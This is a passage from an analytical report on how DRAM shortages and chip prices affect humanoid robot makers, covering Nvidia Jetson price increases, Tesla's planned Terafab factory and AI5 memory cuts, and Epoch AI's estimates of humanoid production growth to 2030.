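The contract price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. This is a 5.5-fold increase, and prices were already climbing in October, so the table may be a little low. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports much steeper rises, of about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third. The third-quarter figure is hard to reconcile with Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which reports that DRAM revenue grew by 24.5 percent.

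Despite higher prices, memory shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, TechRadar reports. With too little memory left for buyers other than data centres, smartphone shipments were 20 percent lower than a year earlier, and PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million. A similar slump in 2022 helped end the car shortage, but this time data centres are taking whatever memory the phone makers give up.

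### Dearer robot computers

In July 2026 Nvidia raised the price of every Jetson, its range of ready-made robot computers, without changing the hardware. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists the old and new prices. A module is the part a company builds into its robot. The T5000 and T4000 are the larger and smaller versions of Jetson Thor, and the Orin modules are from the previous generation.

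| Module | Memory | Old price | New price | Increase | Increase per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | 67% | $16 |
| Thor T4000 | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | 50% | $16 |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | 88% | $22 |
| AGX Orin | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | 100% | $28 |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | 67% | $25 |
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | 33% | $13 |
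| Orin Nano | 4 GB | $199 | $349 | 75% | $38 |

The price of the Thor developer kit, a complete computer for engineers who are designing a robot, rose from $3,499 to $5,499. The T4000's price increase adds $1,000 to the $2,600 worth of chips in a typical humanoid.

Nvidia gave no reason, but higher memory prices can explain most of Thor's increase. By Counterpoint's figures, DRAM rose from 20–30 cents a gigabit before the boom to an average of $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026. There are 8 gigabits in a gigabyte, so 128 GB went from about $260 to $1,950, a rise of nearly $1,700. In February, Nvidia had also raised the price of a desktop AI computer with 128 GB from $3,999 to $4,699, which its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributes to "industry wide memory supply constraints". Memory can't explain every increase on the list, though, since the 4 GB Orin Nano went up by $150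 and the 8 GB version by only $100.

Nvidia is discontinuing the Jetson TX2 and Xavier families, which it introduced between 2017 and 2021, because they use LPDDR4, an older low-power memory that the big manufacturers are abandoning for more profitable kinds. Connect Tech, a Canadian company that builds systems around Jetson modules, told customers to place final orders by 1 July 2026, for delivery no later than 15 July 2027. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* reports that buyers could no longer cancel or return new orders. A company that still builds one of these modules into its robots has to buy several years' supply at once or redesign. For the Xavier NX, the redesign may be modest, since the newer Orin NX is close to a drop-in replacement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end-of-life for some Jetson AI processors due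 to memory shortages*.

Robot makers have responded much as carmakers did, by using less of the scarce part. Nvidia says the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots rewrote software to save up to 15 GB of memory, which let them replace the 64 GB AGX Orin with the 32 GB version. At the new prices, that saves $1,200 per robot. But the smaller module now costs $1,799, which is $200 more than the larger one cost before July.

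Nvidia is also preparing a Thor module with only 32 GB of memory, the T3000, for early 2027. Its memory is as fast as that of the 128 GB T5000, and Callaghan (2026), Connect Tech's chief product officer, writes that it runs AI models at a similar speed. That speed only helps if the model fits in memory, and at two bytes per parameter, 32 GB would hold at most 16 billion parameters, with no room left for the robot's other software.

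Switching to another supplier is harder. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion among robot developers, one participant points to boards with a Rockchip processor and 8 GB of memory, starting at $200. But software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, has to be rewritten to run on them. Another developer had moved lighter work to small PCs and kept Jetson for the demanding tasks. Both alternatives also need DRAM, so switching helps more with Nvidia's prices than with the shortage.

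### What $2,000 means for a robot's price

The $2,000 rise in the T5000's price equals 12.5 percent of the price of a $16,000 robot and 2 percent of the price of a $100,000 one. If makers can't raise their prices, the increase will reduce their gross margins. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for $27,300 before tax at a gross margin of 67 percent, which implies a cost of about $9,000. Another $2,000 in costs would cut the margin to 60 percent. If the same robot sold for $16,000, the margin would fall from 44 percent to 31 percent. On a $100,000 robot with a 40 percent margin, the margin would fall to 38 percent.

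A $16,000 robot probably wouldn't carry a 128 GB module. With a 16 GB Orin NX, the increase is $400, or 2.5 percent of the robot's price. The shortage matters more for the cheap, highly capable robots that companies hope to build later. If Micron is right that future humanoids will need 200 GB, their memory would cost about $3,000 at the average price of late 2026, compared with $400 at 25 cents a gigabit. A company could sell a robot with that much memory for $100,000 but would have trouble selling one for $16,000.

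### Who gets the scarce chips

Memory makers serve the buyers who pay most and commit for longest, and robot makers are poorly placed to do either. Cloud companies have accepted repeated price rises, and TrendForce notes that other customers agree to similar prices to keep their allocations. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory and storage chips at 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. A further doubling of prices would matter even to those companies, but so far they have kept ordering.

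The biggest buyers have also reserved supply years ahead. Micron has signed 26 take-or-pay agreements, under which a customer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. Micron expects them to cover more than 35 percent of its revenue through 2030, and customers have committed $32 billion, or about $1.2 billion per agreement. A company that builds 1,000 robots a year with 64 GB each would spend about $1 million on memory, so it would have almost no bargaining power in negotiating such an agreement.

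Long-term agreements also hold down prices for the buyers who have them. Evertiq reports that price ceilings now cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy, so any further increase would mainly affect purchases without a ceiling. Carmakers seem to have learned from 2021. Levin reports in *The AI Boom Is Making Ordinary Car Parts Harder To Get* that General Motors and Ford both signed long-term supply deals with Micron in the summer of 2026. Park writes that robot companies are now asking for such contracts too.

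Small buyers of memory have to take the sizes that other customers buy. Tesla is cutting the memory in its future robot chips to stretch its supply. It first reduced one chip to 72 GB, then went back up to 96 GB because it would have been almost the only customer for the smaller configuration.

Most robot makers can avoid these negotiations by buying a Jetson with the memory already on it. Nvidia is one of the world's most important memory customers, and SK hynix is working with it on low-power memory for Jetson Thor, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Humanoid robots eyed as next driver of memory chip demand* (2026). A start-up with 50 robots benefits from that relationship, but it also depends on where Nvidia decides to use its memory, and Nvidia earns far more from data centres than from robots. Carmakers were in a similar position in 2021, several steps away from the factories that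 made their chips.

Robot demand is tiny, which also makes this shortage easy to solve in principle. At $1.90 a gigabit, the DRAM for every humanoid built in 2026 would cost about $16 million, while the industry sells nearly $200 billion worth in a quarter. Even in 2030, any of the three big manufacturers could supply all the humanoids Counterpoint expects without building a new factory. Until robot production is many times larger, the share of the memory supply that robot makers can obtain is what limits them, and a good contract can change that share within months.

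### When memory might get cheaper

Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from mid-2027 to after 2030. Micron's first new factory in Idaho will not produce wafers until the middle of 2027, and the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK hynix says the shortage will last through 2030. In June 2026, South Korea's government and its two big memory makers announced a huge investment programme. Hu (2026), in *科技周报｜宇树科技IPO注册获批；韩国政企发布超大规模AI相关投资计划*, reports that the programme should double the country's DRAM capacity in five years. That is growth of about 15 percent a year, no faster than the growth so far, which has not kept up with demand.

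TrendForce expects memory contract prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly, by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter and by 0 to 5 percent in each of the third and fourth, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If so, memory will cost 8 to 31 percent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027, and neither forecast would bring the price of a T5000 back to $2,999.

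Others expect memory prices to fall. Freedom Bunker's *New DRAM Demand Source Could Surge 20-Fold By 2030* (2026) reports that Jason Chen, the chairman of the Taiwanese PC maker Acer, said in September that prices could start to drop in the second half of 2027. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Fortune that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived, which he expects in late 2027 or 2028. Chen's company buys memory, so he would like it to be cheaper, while SK hynix and Micron profit when customers fear a long shortage and sign contracts. Past booms support Shih's forecast, but the take-or-pay agreements are new. If AI demand weakened, customers would still have to pay for the memory they had reserved, so manufacturers would have less reason to cut prices.

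The Chinese company CXMT could bring relief sooner. It has begun mass production of advanced memory, and its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 7.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 9.5 percent in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Its revenue nearly doubled, though much of the increase came from higher prices. EconoTimes reports that most of the new capacity planned in China should be available within two years. This could help even robot makers that don't buy from CXMT, because Chinese phone makers that switch to it leave more Korean and American memory for others. But it will take a lot of extra memory to make a difference. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2026, manufacturers were still rationing the low-power memory they sell to phone makers and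 moving capacity to servers.

### Lost margin or lost robots

No robot maker appears to have reported losing output because of the memory shortage. Park describes difficulty in getting enough memory on time but names no company that missed deliveries. By Counterpoint's count, humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, when memory prices were rising fastest. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the year's shipments from 51,000 to 75,000 in late August, a month after the Jetson price rise. There is no sign of unfinished robots being stored until memory arrives, though makers might have built even more if memory had been cheap.

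Even the evidence for lost margin is thin. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that Unitree's revenue grew 70 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell 17 percent. But its research spending rose by about 90 million yuan, nearly four times the fall in profit. Its gross margin, which excludes research spending, was 54 percent over the first nine months, down from nearly 60 percent a year earlier, according to ITHome's *宇树科技上市后首份财报公布* (2026). Higher memory prices may have contributed, but so may Unitree's own price cuts. SemiAnalysis found that Unitree had lowered the price of its humanoids from more than $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months. Nvidia's list prices therefore remain the best-documented cost to robot makers.

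Carmakers had the opposite experience. They lost production of millions of vehicles, but their profits held up well. The difference is partly due to the kind of chip. Engineers can often make do with less memory, as UBTech did, but a motor can't run without a controller. Robot makers also sell so few machines that a modest stockpile can last them months. A company that builds 5,000 robots a year could stockpile six months' worth of T5000 modules for $12.5 million.

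The cheap chips that stopped car production are now getting scarcer too. Hu reports that about 20 chipmakers, including Infineon and Texas Instruments, raised prices around the end of June 2026, mainly for power semiconductors. AI data centres need these to manage their electricity, and robots need them in every joint. Some products took about a year to arrive, and customers made waits longer by ordering more than they needed in case supplies got worse. Levin reports that executives at Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, described similar trouble with the glass fibre in circuit boards and with capacitors, a part they had hardly thought about before.

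## Tesla's Optimus robot and its planned chip factory

Most robot makers buy their chips and try to secure enough through contracts, but Tesla also wants to make its own. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla needed a very large chip factory "to remove the probable constraint in three or four years", meaning a likely chip shortage in 2029 or 2030 (Bloomberg, *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips*, 2026). The factory, which Musk calls Terafab, would make and package logic and memory chips, all in the United States.

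Musk had raised the idea in November 2025, when he told shareholders that even the best case for suppliers' output was "still not enough", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab may be the*. He has since made the case more forcefully. In April he said Tesla expected to run short of chips because output, especially of memory, was growing too slowly, and he denied that Terafab was a way to get lower prices from suppliers (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). In July he said that Tesla would not have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus without Terafab, according to a transcript from AllMind (2026). A month later Tesla wrote that it and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, would need more chips than current and future world production could supply, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX is building world' largest semiconductor plant in US*.

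### The plan for Terafab

Tesla is building a research factory next to its car plant in Austin, Texas. Musk estimated in April that it would cost about $3 billion and process a few thousand wafers a month, enough to test whether a production method works. It will also make its own masks, which carry the patterns that lithography machines project onto wafers, so engineers can try new designs quickly. Tesla had ordered equipment by July and plans to start commissioning it in 2027, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Musk hopes for a first test chip in May or June 2027. It will contain only SRAM, a simple memory circuit that chipmakers use to refine a new process.

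SpaceX will build the first phase of the main plant in Grimes County, north-west of Houston. The plant is planned to cover 100 million square feet (about 9 square kilometres), with an initial investment of more than $16.8 billion, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*. In a filing with the county in May, SpaceX had put the cost at $55 billion, and possibly as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). In October Musk said that equipment alone would cost tens of billions of dollars by early 2028 and the total would probably pass $100 billion in the long term. Tesla and SpaceX have not yet agreed on who pays for what, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026).

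Intel joined the project in April. Terafab plans to use Intel's newest production process, 14A, which Intel was still developing when Musk announced the choice. Terafab has also talked to TSMC about licensing its technology, but a deal is unlikely, according to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*. The same article relays a report that Terafab has told equipment suppliers it aims for a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. World capacity at 7 nanometres or finer is now about a million wafers a month, so Terafab's logic lines would increase it by nearly a third.

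Terafab told ASML in the summer of 2026 that it might need up to 100 EUV lithography machines between 2027 and 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion. That number is roughly in line with the wafer target. Suppose each logic wafer needs 25 EUV exposures, each memory wafer needs 6, and one machine can do 100,000 exposures a month. Then 300,000 logic wafers a month would need 75 machines and 700,000 memory wafers a month would need 42, or 117 in all.

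If ASML expands as planned and then holds output at 110 machines a year, it will build a little over 400 between 2027 and 2030, so Terafab would take about a quarter of them. ASML had included little of this demand in its own forecasts because people inside the company considered the plan too ambitious. Terafab also may not have ordered the machines. When an analyst asked Musk in October whether SpaceX had ordered any, he thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but didn't answer directly, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*.

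At least one machine seems to be on its way, though its delivery has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027. 聯合新聞網 attributes the delay to ASML, while 东方财富网's *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备* (2026) says Terafab itself is behind schedule. The cause matters because Musk's companies can work on construction delays themselves but can do little about a queue at ASML.

Musk's latest target for volume production is the third quarter of 2028. He called the date "very aggressive", put "big error bars" on it, and said the fourth quarter was possible. A chip factory typically takes 38 months to build in the United States and 20 months in Taiwan. Counting from August 2026, when Texas announced the project, the first wafers would come in October 2029 at the American pace or April 2028 at the Taiwanese pace. To meet the target, SpaceX would have to build in Texas almost as fast as experienced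 builders do in Taiwan, and then raise output much faster than TSMC usually does.

### Robots' share of Terafab

Terafab's planned output is far more than Optimus alone would need. Tesla currently plans to build a million robots a year at its plant in Fremont, California, and eventually 10 million a year at a second plant in Texas. At about 100 good processors per wafer, 10 million robots would need 100,000 wafers a year, or 8,300 a month. That is less than 3 percent of Terafab's planned logic output. Fremont's million robots would need 830 wafers a month, which even the research factory could process, though a research line rarely produces as many working chips per wafer as a mature one.

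Memory would take a larger share. Tesla now plans 96 GB for the AI5, the chip it is developing for Optimus. If world DRAM capacity is about 2 million wafers a month and yields 40 exabytes a year, one wafer holds enough memory for 17 robots. Making ten million robots a year would then take about 50,000 wafers a month, or 7 percent of the capacity of Terafab's memory lines.

Most of the remaining chips would go to data centres and satellites. Terafab's stated goal is to make enough AI chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. If a robot's computer draws 200 watts, the computers in 10 million robots would draw 2 gigawatts, or 0.2 percent of the goal. In March, Musk described making chips for 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing a year on Earth and a terawatt in space, according to *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab"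 to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026). Tesla's statement that the world can't make enough chips may well be true for SpaceX's satellites, but it is weak evidence of a chip shortage for robots.

### Less memory in each robot

On 1 October 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would cut the memory of its AI5 chip from 144 GB to 72 GB and that of its successor, the AI6, from 216 GB to 144 GB. IT之家's *马斯克：为推进 Optimus 机器人量产，特斯拉 AI5 芯片内存用量砍半* reports that he was replying to a user on X who had calculated that 10 billion robots with 200 GB each would need 2 trillion GB, against world production of about 45 billion GB a year. At that rate, making enough memory for the robots would take about 44 years. Musk said the cut was the only way to get enough volume for Optimus and also greatly reduced costs, according to BuzzArena's *Tesla veut faire d'Optimus un robot produit en masse*. Soon afterwards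 he raised the AI5's memory to 96 GB.

The table below uses the average DRAM price of late 2026, $1.90 a gigabit, for both chips. The last column shows how many robots Tesla could equip with 100 petabytes of memory, or 0.25 percent of the world's 2026 output, assuming one chip per robot.

| Chip | Memory | Cost of the memory | Robots from 100 petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI5, original plan | 144 GB | $2,190 | 690,000 |
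| AI5, first cut | 72 GB | $1,090 | 1.4 million |
| AI5, current plan | 96 GB | $1,460 | 1 million |
| AI6, original plan | 216 GB | $3,280 | 460,000 |
| AI6, current plan | 144 GB | $2,190 | 690,000 |

The current plan for the AI5 saves about $730 per robot and lets Tesla build 50 percent more robots from the same amount of memory. No other humanoid maker is known to have changed a chip's design so openly because of the shortage.

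Musk argued that the cut would barely affect performance, because bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read its memory, matters more than capacity and would stay the same. The AI5 has 12 memory modules around its processor, according to TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML*. Each module has its own connections to the processor, so bandwidth depends on the number of modules and their speed, not on how much each one stores. If the modules are all the same size, each held 12 GB in the original plan, 6 GB after the first cut and 8 GB now.

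TecnoAndroid's *Tesla AI5, Musk cambia ancora idea* reports that Musk went back up to 96 GB of memory for the AI5 because Tesla would otherwise have been the only company using the smallest version of that memory.

If the memory delivers 1,000 GB a second and the robot has to update its movements 20 times a second, a model that reads all its parameters for each update can't be larger than 50 GB. A model of that size would leave 46 GB of the 96 GB of memory for a slower planning model, camera data and other software, compared with 22 GB if Tesla had stayed at 72 GB. So Musk's defence is convincing for the model that controls movement but less so for planning, where a robot can wait longer and a larger model may make better decisions.

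Tesla's cars offer some evidence on both sides. In April, Musk said that Hardware 3, an older car computer, would never support unsupervised driving, and he blamed its bandwidth, which is an eighth of its successor's. This supports his view that bandwidth is the usual limit. But Tesla had once expected Hardware 3 to be good enough, and it now proposes to replace the computers and cameras of customers who paid for self-driving. If Tesla is wrong about 96 GB, it could have to replace computers in its robots too. On the same call, Musk said Tesla would double the memory of its current car computer, the AI4, from 32 GB to 64 GB while raising bandwidth by only about 10 percent. He described this as a move to newer memory chips, so it doesn't prove that Tesla needs the capacity, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra capacity is worth little.

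### What is holding up Optimus

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started making Optimus on its high-volume line in Fremont. Workers had cleared out the old Model S and Model X line in 46 days, and most of the equipment for making a million robots a year was in place, according to IT之家's *特斯拉开始在弗里蒙特工厂生产 Optimus 人形机器人，马斯克称达周产 2 万台仍需约一年甚至更久* (2026). Musk expected to need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, which is about a million a year. Tesla did not disclose how many robots it had made or how many orders it had, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026).

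Musk listed the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved problems, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. He did not list a shortage of chips. A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware, and Musk agreed. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they don't heal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The engineer also said that the robot's custom gears might not be reliable enough. Musk has also mentioned the supply of magnets from China.

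He expects to solve the design and reliability problems around the end of 2027 and to start deliveries to other companies then. In the meantime, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for its own use and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. This would supply data that Tesla can't yet collect from customers' robots, as it does from their cars. If each robot has one AI5, 20,000 of them would need about 200 wafers of processors and 1.9 petabytes of memory, or 0.005 percent of world DRAM output. A chip shortage is very unlikely to stop Tesla from building that many.

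The novelty of the parts is a much better explanation for the slow start. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from established suppliers. For Optimus it has had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself, and Musk expects this to be the hardest production ramp in the company's history. His remark that output moves as fast as the slowest of 10,000 parts also explains why dates are so hard to predict. If each part independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance of having all 10,000 would be

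$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

or about 1 in 22,000. Even at 99.99 percent per part, it would be only 37 percent. In reality the delays aren't independent, since one redesigned hand can hold up dozens of parts at once, but a few late parts are almost certain in a product this new.

Chips could still delay a better version of the robot. Tesla plans to put its AI5 chip into Optimus around April 2027. In November Musk said the AI5 would go to Optimus while cars stayed on the AI4, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). The AI5 is in pilot production, and Tesla wants large volumes in 2027. TecnoAndroid reports that large volumes are now unlikely that year, largely because Global Unichip, a Taiwanese company that works on the design, gave its limited capacity at TSMC to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google.

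If that report is right, data-centre chips have already taken priority over a robot chip. Samsung has begun trial production of the AI5 in Texas, so Tesla has a second source. Tesla could probably also keep building robots with the AI4, which it already buys for its cars, although that would limit the AI models the robots could run. A delay to the AI5 would then make the robots less capable without necessarily reducing their number.

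Memory would become a bigger problem at Fremont's full rate. Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace and 32 GB per car, its cars use about 62 petabytes of memory a year. A million robots with 96 GB each would need another 96 petabytes, and doubling the memory in the cars would add 62 more. Tesla would have to buy three and a half times as much memory as it does now, from suppliers that are already rationing it. The total would still be only about 0.6 percent of world output. In July, Musk thanked Micron for what he called a very significant allocation on reasonable terms.

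### Whether chips could limit Tesla by 2030

Musk's forecast depends on how many robots Tesla will be making by then, and his record of predicting Optimus production is poor. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would make roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla missed the target, and a year later Musk admitted that none of its robots were doing useful work in its factories, according to Electrek. In April 2026 he expected production to start in late July or August, but Tesla did not announce the start until October.

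If Fremont nevertheless reaches a million robots a year by the end of 2027, and Tesla's output then doubles every year, it would pass 10 million a year in early 2031. Chips would start to limit production at about that level if robot makers could get 5 percent of world supply, though Tesla would have to share that 5 percent with every other robot maker. The forecast of 2029 or 2030 therefore requires output to grow even faster, or robot makers to get a much smaller share of the supply. Each delay to Optimus also postpones Tesla's need for the chips, so Terafab could open years late without reducing the number of robots Tesla makes.

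Musk also stands to benefit if people believe his forecast of a chip shortage. He runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which are discussing a merger, and both boards have to approve deals between them. A coming shortage helps to justify a project that may cost more than $100 billion and has already received a state tax break of $1.66 billion, according to Jalopnik. If most of the chips are for SpaceX, Optimus's need for chips is also one of the main reasons for Tesla's shareholders to pay for part of the plant. But Musk owns a large stake in both companies and would lose heavily if the factory stood idle, so he probably does believe that a shortage is coming. That doesn't make his estimate of its date any more accurate.

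Even if he is right about the shortage, Terafab may not solve it. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said a new customer would probably wait a couple of years for an ASML machine. The machine due in early 2027 suggests that Terafab may get its first one sooner, but 100 machines would be harder to get because existing customers have taken almost all of ASML's output through 2027.

Expertise may be harder to get than machines. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned that matching TSMC's engineering, science and "artistry" was extremely hard. He was speaking at a TSMC event, and Nvidia depends on TSMC for most of its chips, but new chipmakers do tend to struggle for years to get enough working chips from each wafer. Intel can help with logic, but it stopped making DRAM in the 1980s. Memory accounts for 70 percent of Terafab's planned wafers, and the project has announced no partner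 that makes DRAM. Rasgon also doubted the plan to put logic, memory and packaging in one plant, since each has different production steps and economics.

Musk's best argument is that a new factory takes three to five years to reach full output, so a company that expects to run out of chips in 2030 can't wait until then to act. Acting early can be worth it even if the shortage is unlikely. Suppose a lack of chips would prevent Tesla from selling a million robots a year for five years, each at a profit of $10,000. Tesla would lose $50 billion in profit. A one-in-three chance of that loss would justify spending about $17 billion to prevent it, which is roughly the cost of Terafab's first phase.

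But this argument supports reserving chips early, which doesn't require owning a factory. At late-2026 prices, the memory for a million robots a year would cost about $1.5 billion. Committing to buy that amount every year for a decade would cost Tesla less than the first phase of Terafab. It is already moving toward early reservations through its Micron allocation and a Samsung factory in Texas that a Tesla executive described as largely dedicated to the company's future projects.

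However, a contract only moves chips from one buyer to another unless the supplier also builds more capacity. If robots needed tens of percent of world supply, somebody would have to build more chip factories, but contracts should be enough for the million robots a year that Fremont can make. According to 聯合新聞網, Terafab's team is considering having Intel make Tesla's future chips in Intel's factories if Terafab runs late.

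## Epoch AI's estimate of how fast humanoid production could grow

Whether robot makers run short of chips by 2030 depends on how many robots they can build by then. Denain and Rivière estimated this for the whole industry in their April 2026 study for Epoch AI. In their main scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and demand for them suddenly becomes almost unlimited. They think makers could clearly be building 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million. The part most likely to limit production is the reducer, the precision gearbox in a robot's joints.

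Epoch AI looked at how fast other industries grew after a sudden rise in demand, and counted the factories and parts that millions of robots would need. In both analyses, it assumed that people run the expansion and left out robots that help to build more robots.

### Robot production in 2025

The study covers five types of robot. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into yearly growth.

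| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Output multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.1 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3 |

If humanoid output kept quadrupling, it would pass 65 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from a tiny base and there is a lack of buyers with practical uses for the robots. But they don't dismiss it, because humanoid production is growing faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines.

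The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Even an old industry can speed up again, as robotic arms did when China's factories began buying them in large numbers in the 2010s, after years in which growth had levelled off.

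### Growth after past demand shocks

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after six earlier demand shocks to see what a new one might do. FPV drones are small drones that a pilot steers using an onboard camera.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
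| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI takes 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, leaving out the highest figure, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Rubber production started from almost nothing and took four years to build up even with huge government spending. The figure for drones looks surprisingly low, given that workshops without the backing of a factory eventually made more than 2 million a year.

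For humanoids, the calculation starts from an assumed output of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. By then growth has slowed to one doubling every 9 months, so output multiplies by 2.52 a year. The shock raises that multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 for three years:

$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 9 \text{ million}$$

$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 34 \text{ million}$$

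The study's estimate, after rounding, is 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Without any shock, production would reach 3.2 million a year at its existing growth rate, so the estimate depends heavily on how fast production is growing before the shock.

The upper end is hard to believe, because it requires output to multiply by 5.5 a year for three years, which none of the six industries managed. If humanoid production grew as fast as tank production did during the war, it would reach 1.4 million a year at the Soviet rate or 18 million at the American rate. Denain and Rivière think the estimate could be too low or too high. Demand for robots that can replace manual workers could be much larger than demand for anything in the table, and would attract more money. But robot makers can't order car factories to switch to making robots, as wartime governments could with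 tanks.

### Factories for 10 million robots a year

A boom in factory building would take months to raise humanoid production. Denain and Rivière allow 6 to 9 months for a factory in China, though factories there usually take 10 to 12. Tesla's Shanghai plant took 8 months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, and assembling a car is fairly similar to assembling a humanoid. Western companies can avoid a wait of two years or more by converting car plants. Ford, for example, converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

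The components supplier Lingyi iTech took one Chinese plant from planning to production even faster, in four months, according to a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). The first phase has a target of 10,000 robots a year, but Lingyi hopes to reach 500,000 by 2030.

Denain and Rivière base their floor-space estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics plans to produce 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60 percent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car plant. Ten million robots a year would then need about 110 million square feet, slightly more than SpaceX plans for Terafab. But RoboFab currently makes at most 500 robots a year, and at that rate 10 million a year would need 1.4 billion square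 feet.

The staffing estimate is less reliable. The study projects that it would take 40,000 workers to build the plants and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, based on battery and car factories. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. Scaling that up by floor area gives 790,000 workers, more than six times the top of the study's range. Large plants should need fewer people per robot, but a sixfold reduction is a lot to expect from a young industry.

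Output can rise quickly once a production line exists. Figure reports that it went from building one robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days, or about 8,800 a year if the line never stopped. But having factory space doesn't guarantee a supply of parts. *How quickly could robots scale up* compares robots with cars by weight, and one reader pointed out in the discussion that a robot has more motors and joints than a car.

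### Reducers, screws and sensors

A reducer works much like a low gear on a bicycle. If its ratio is 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with almost 100 times the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg.

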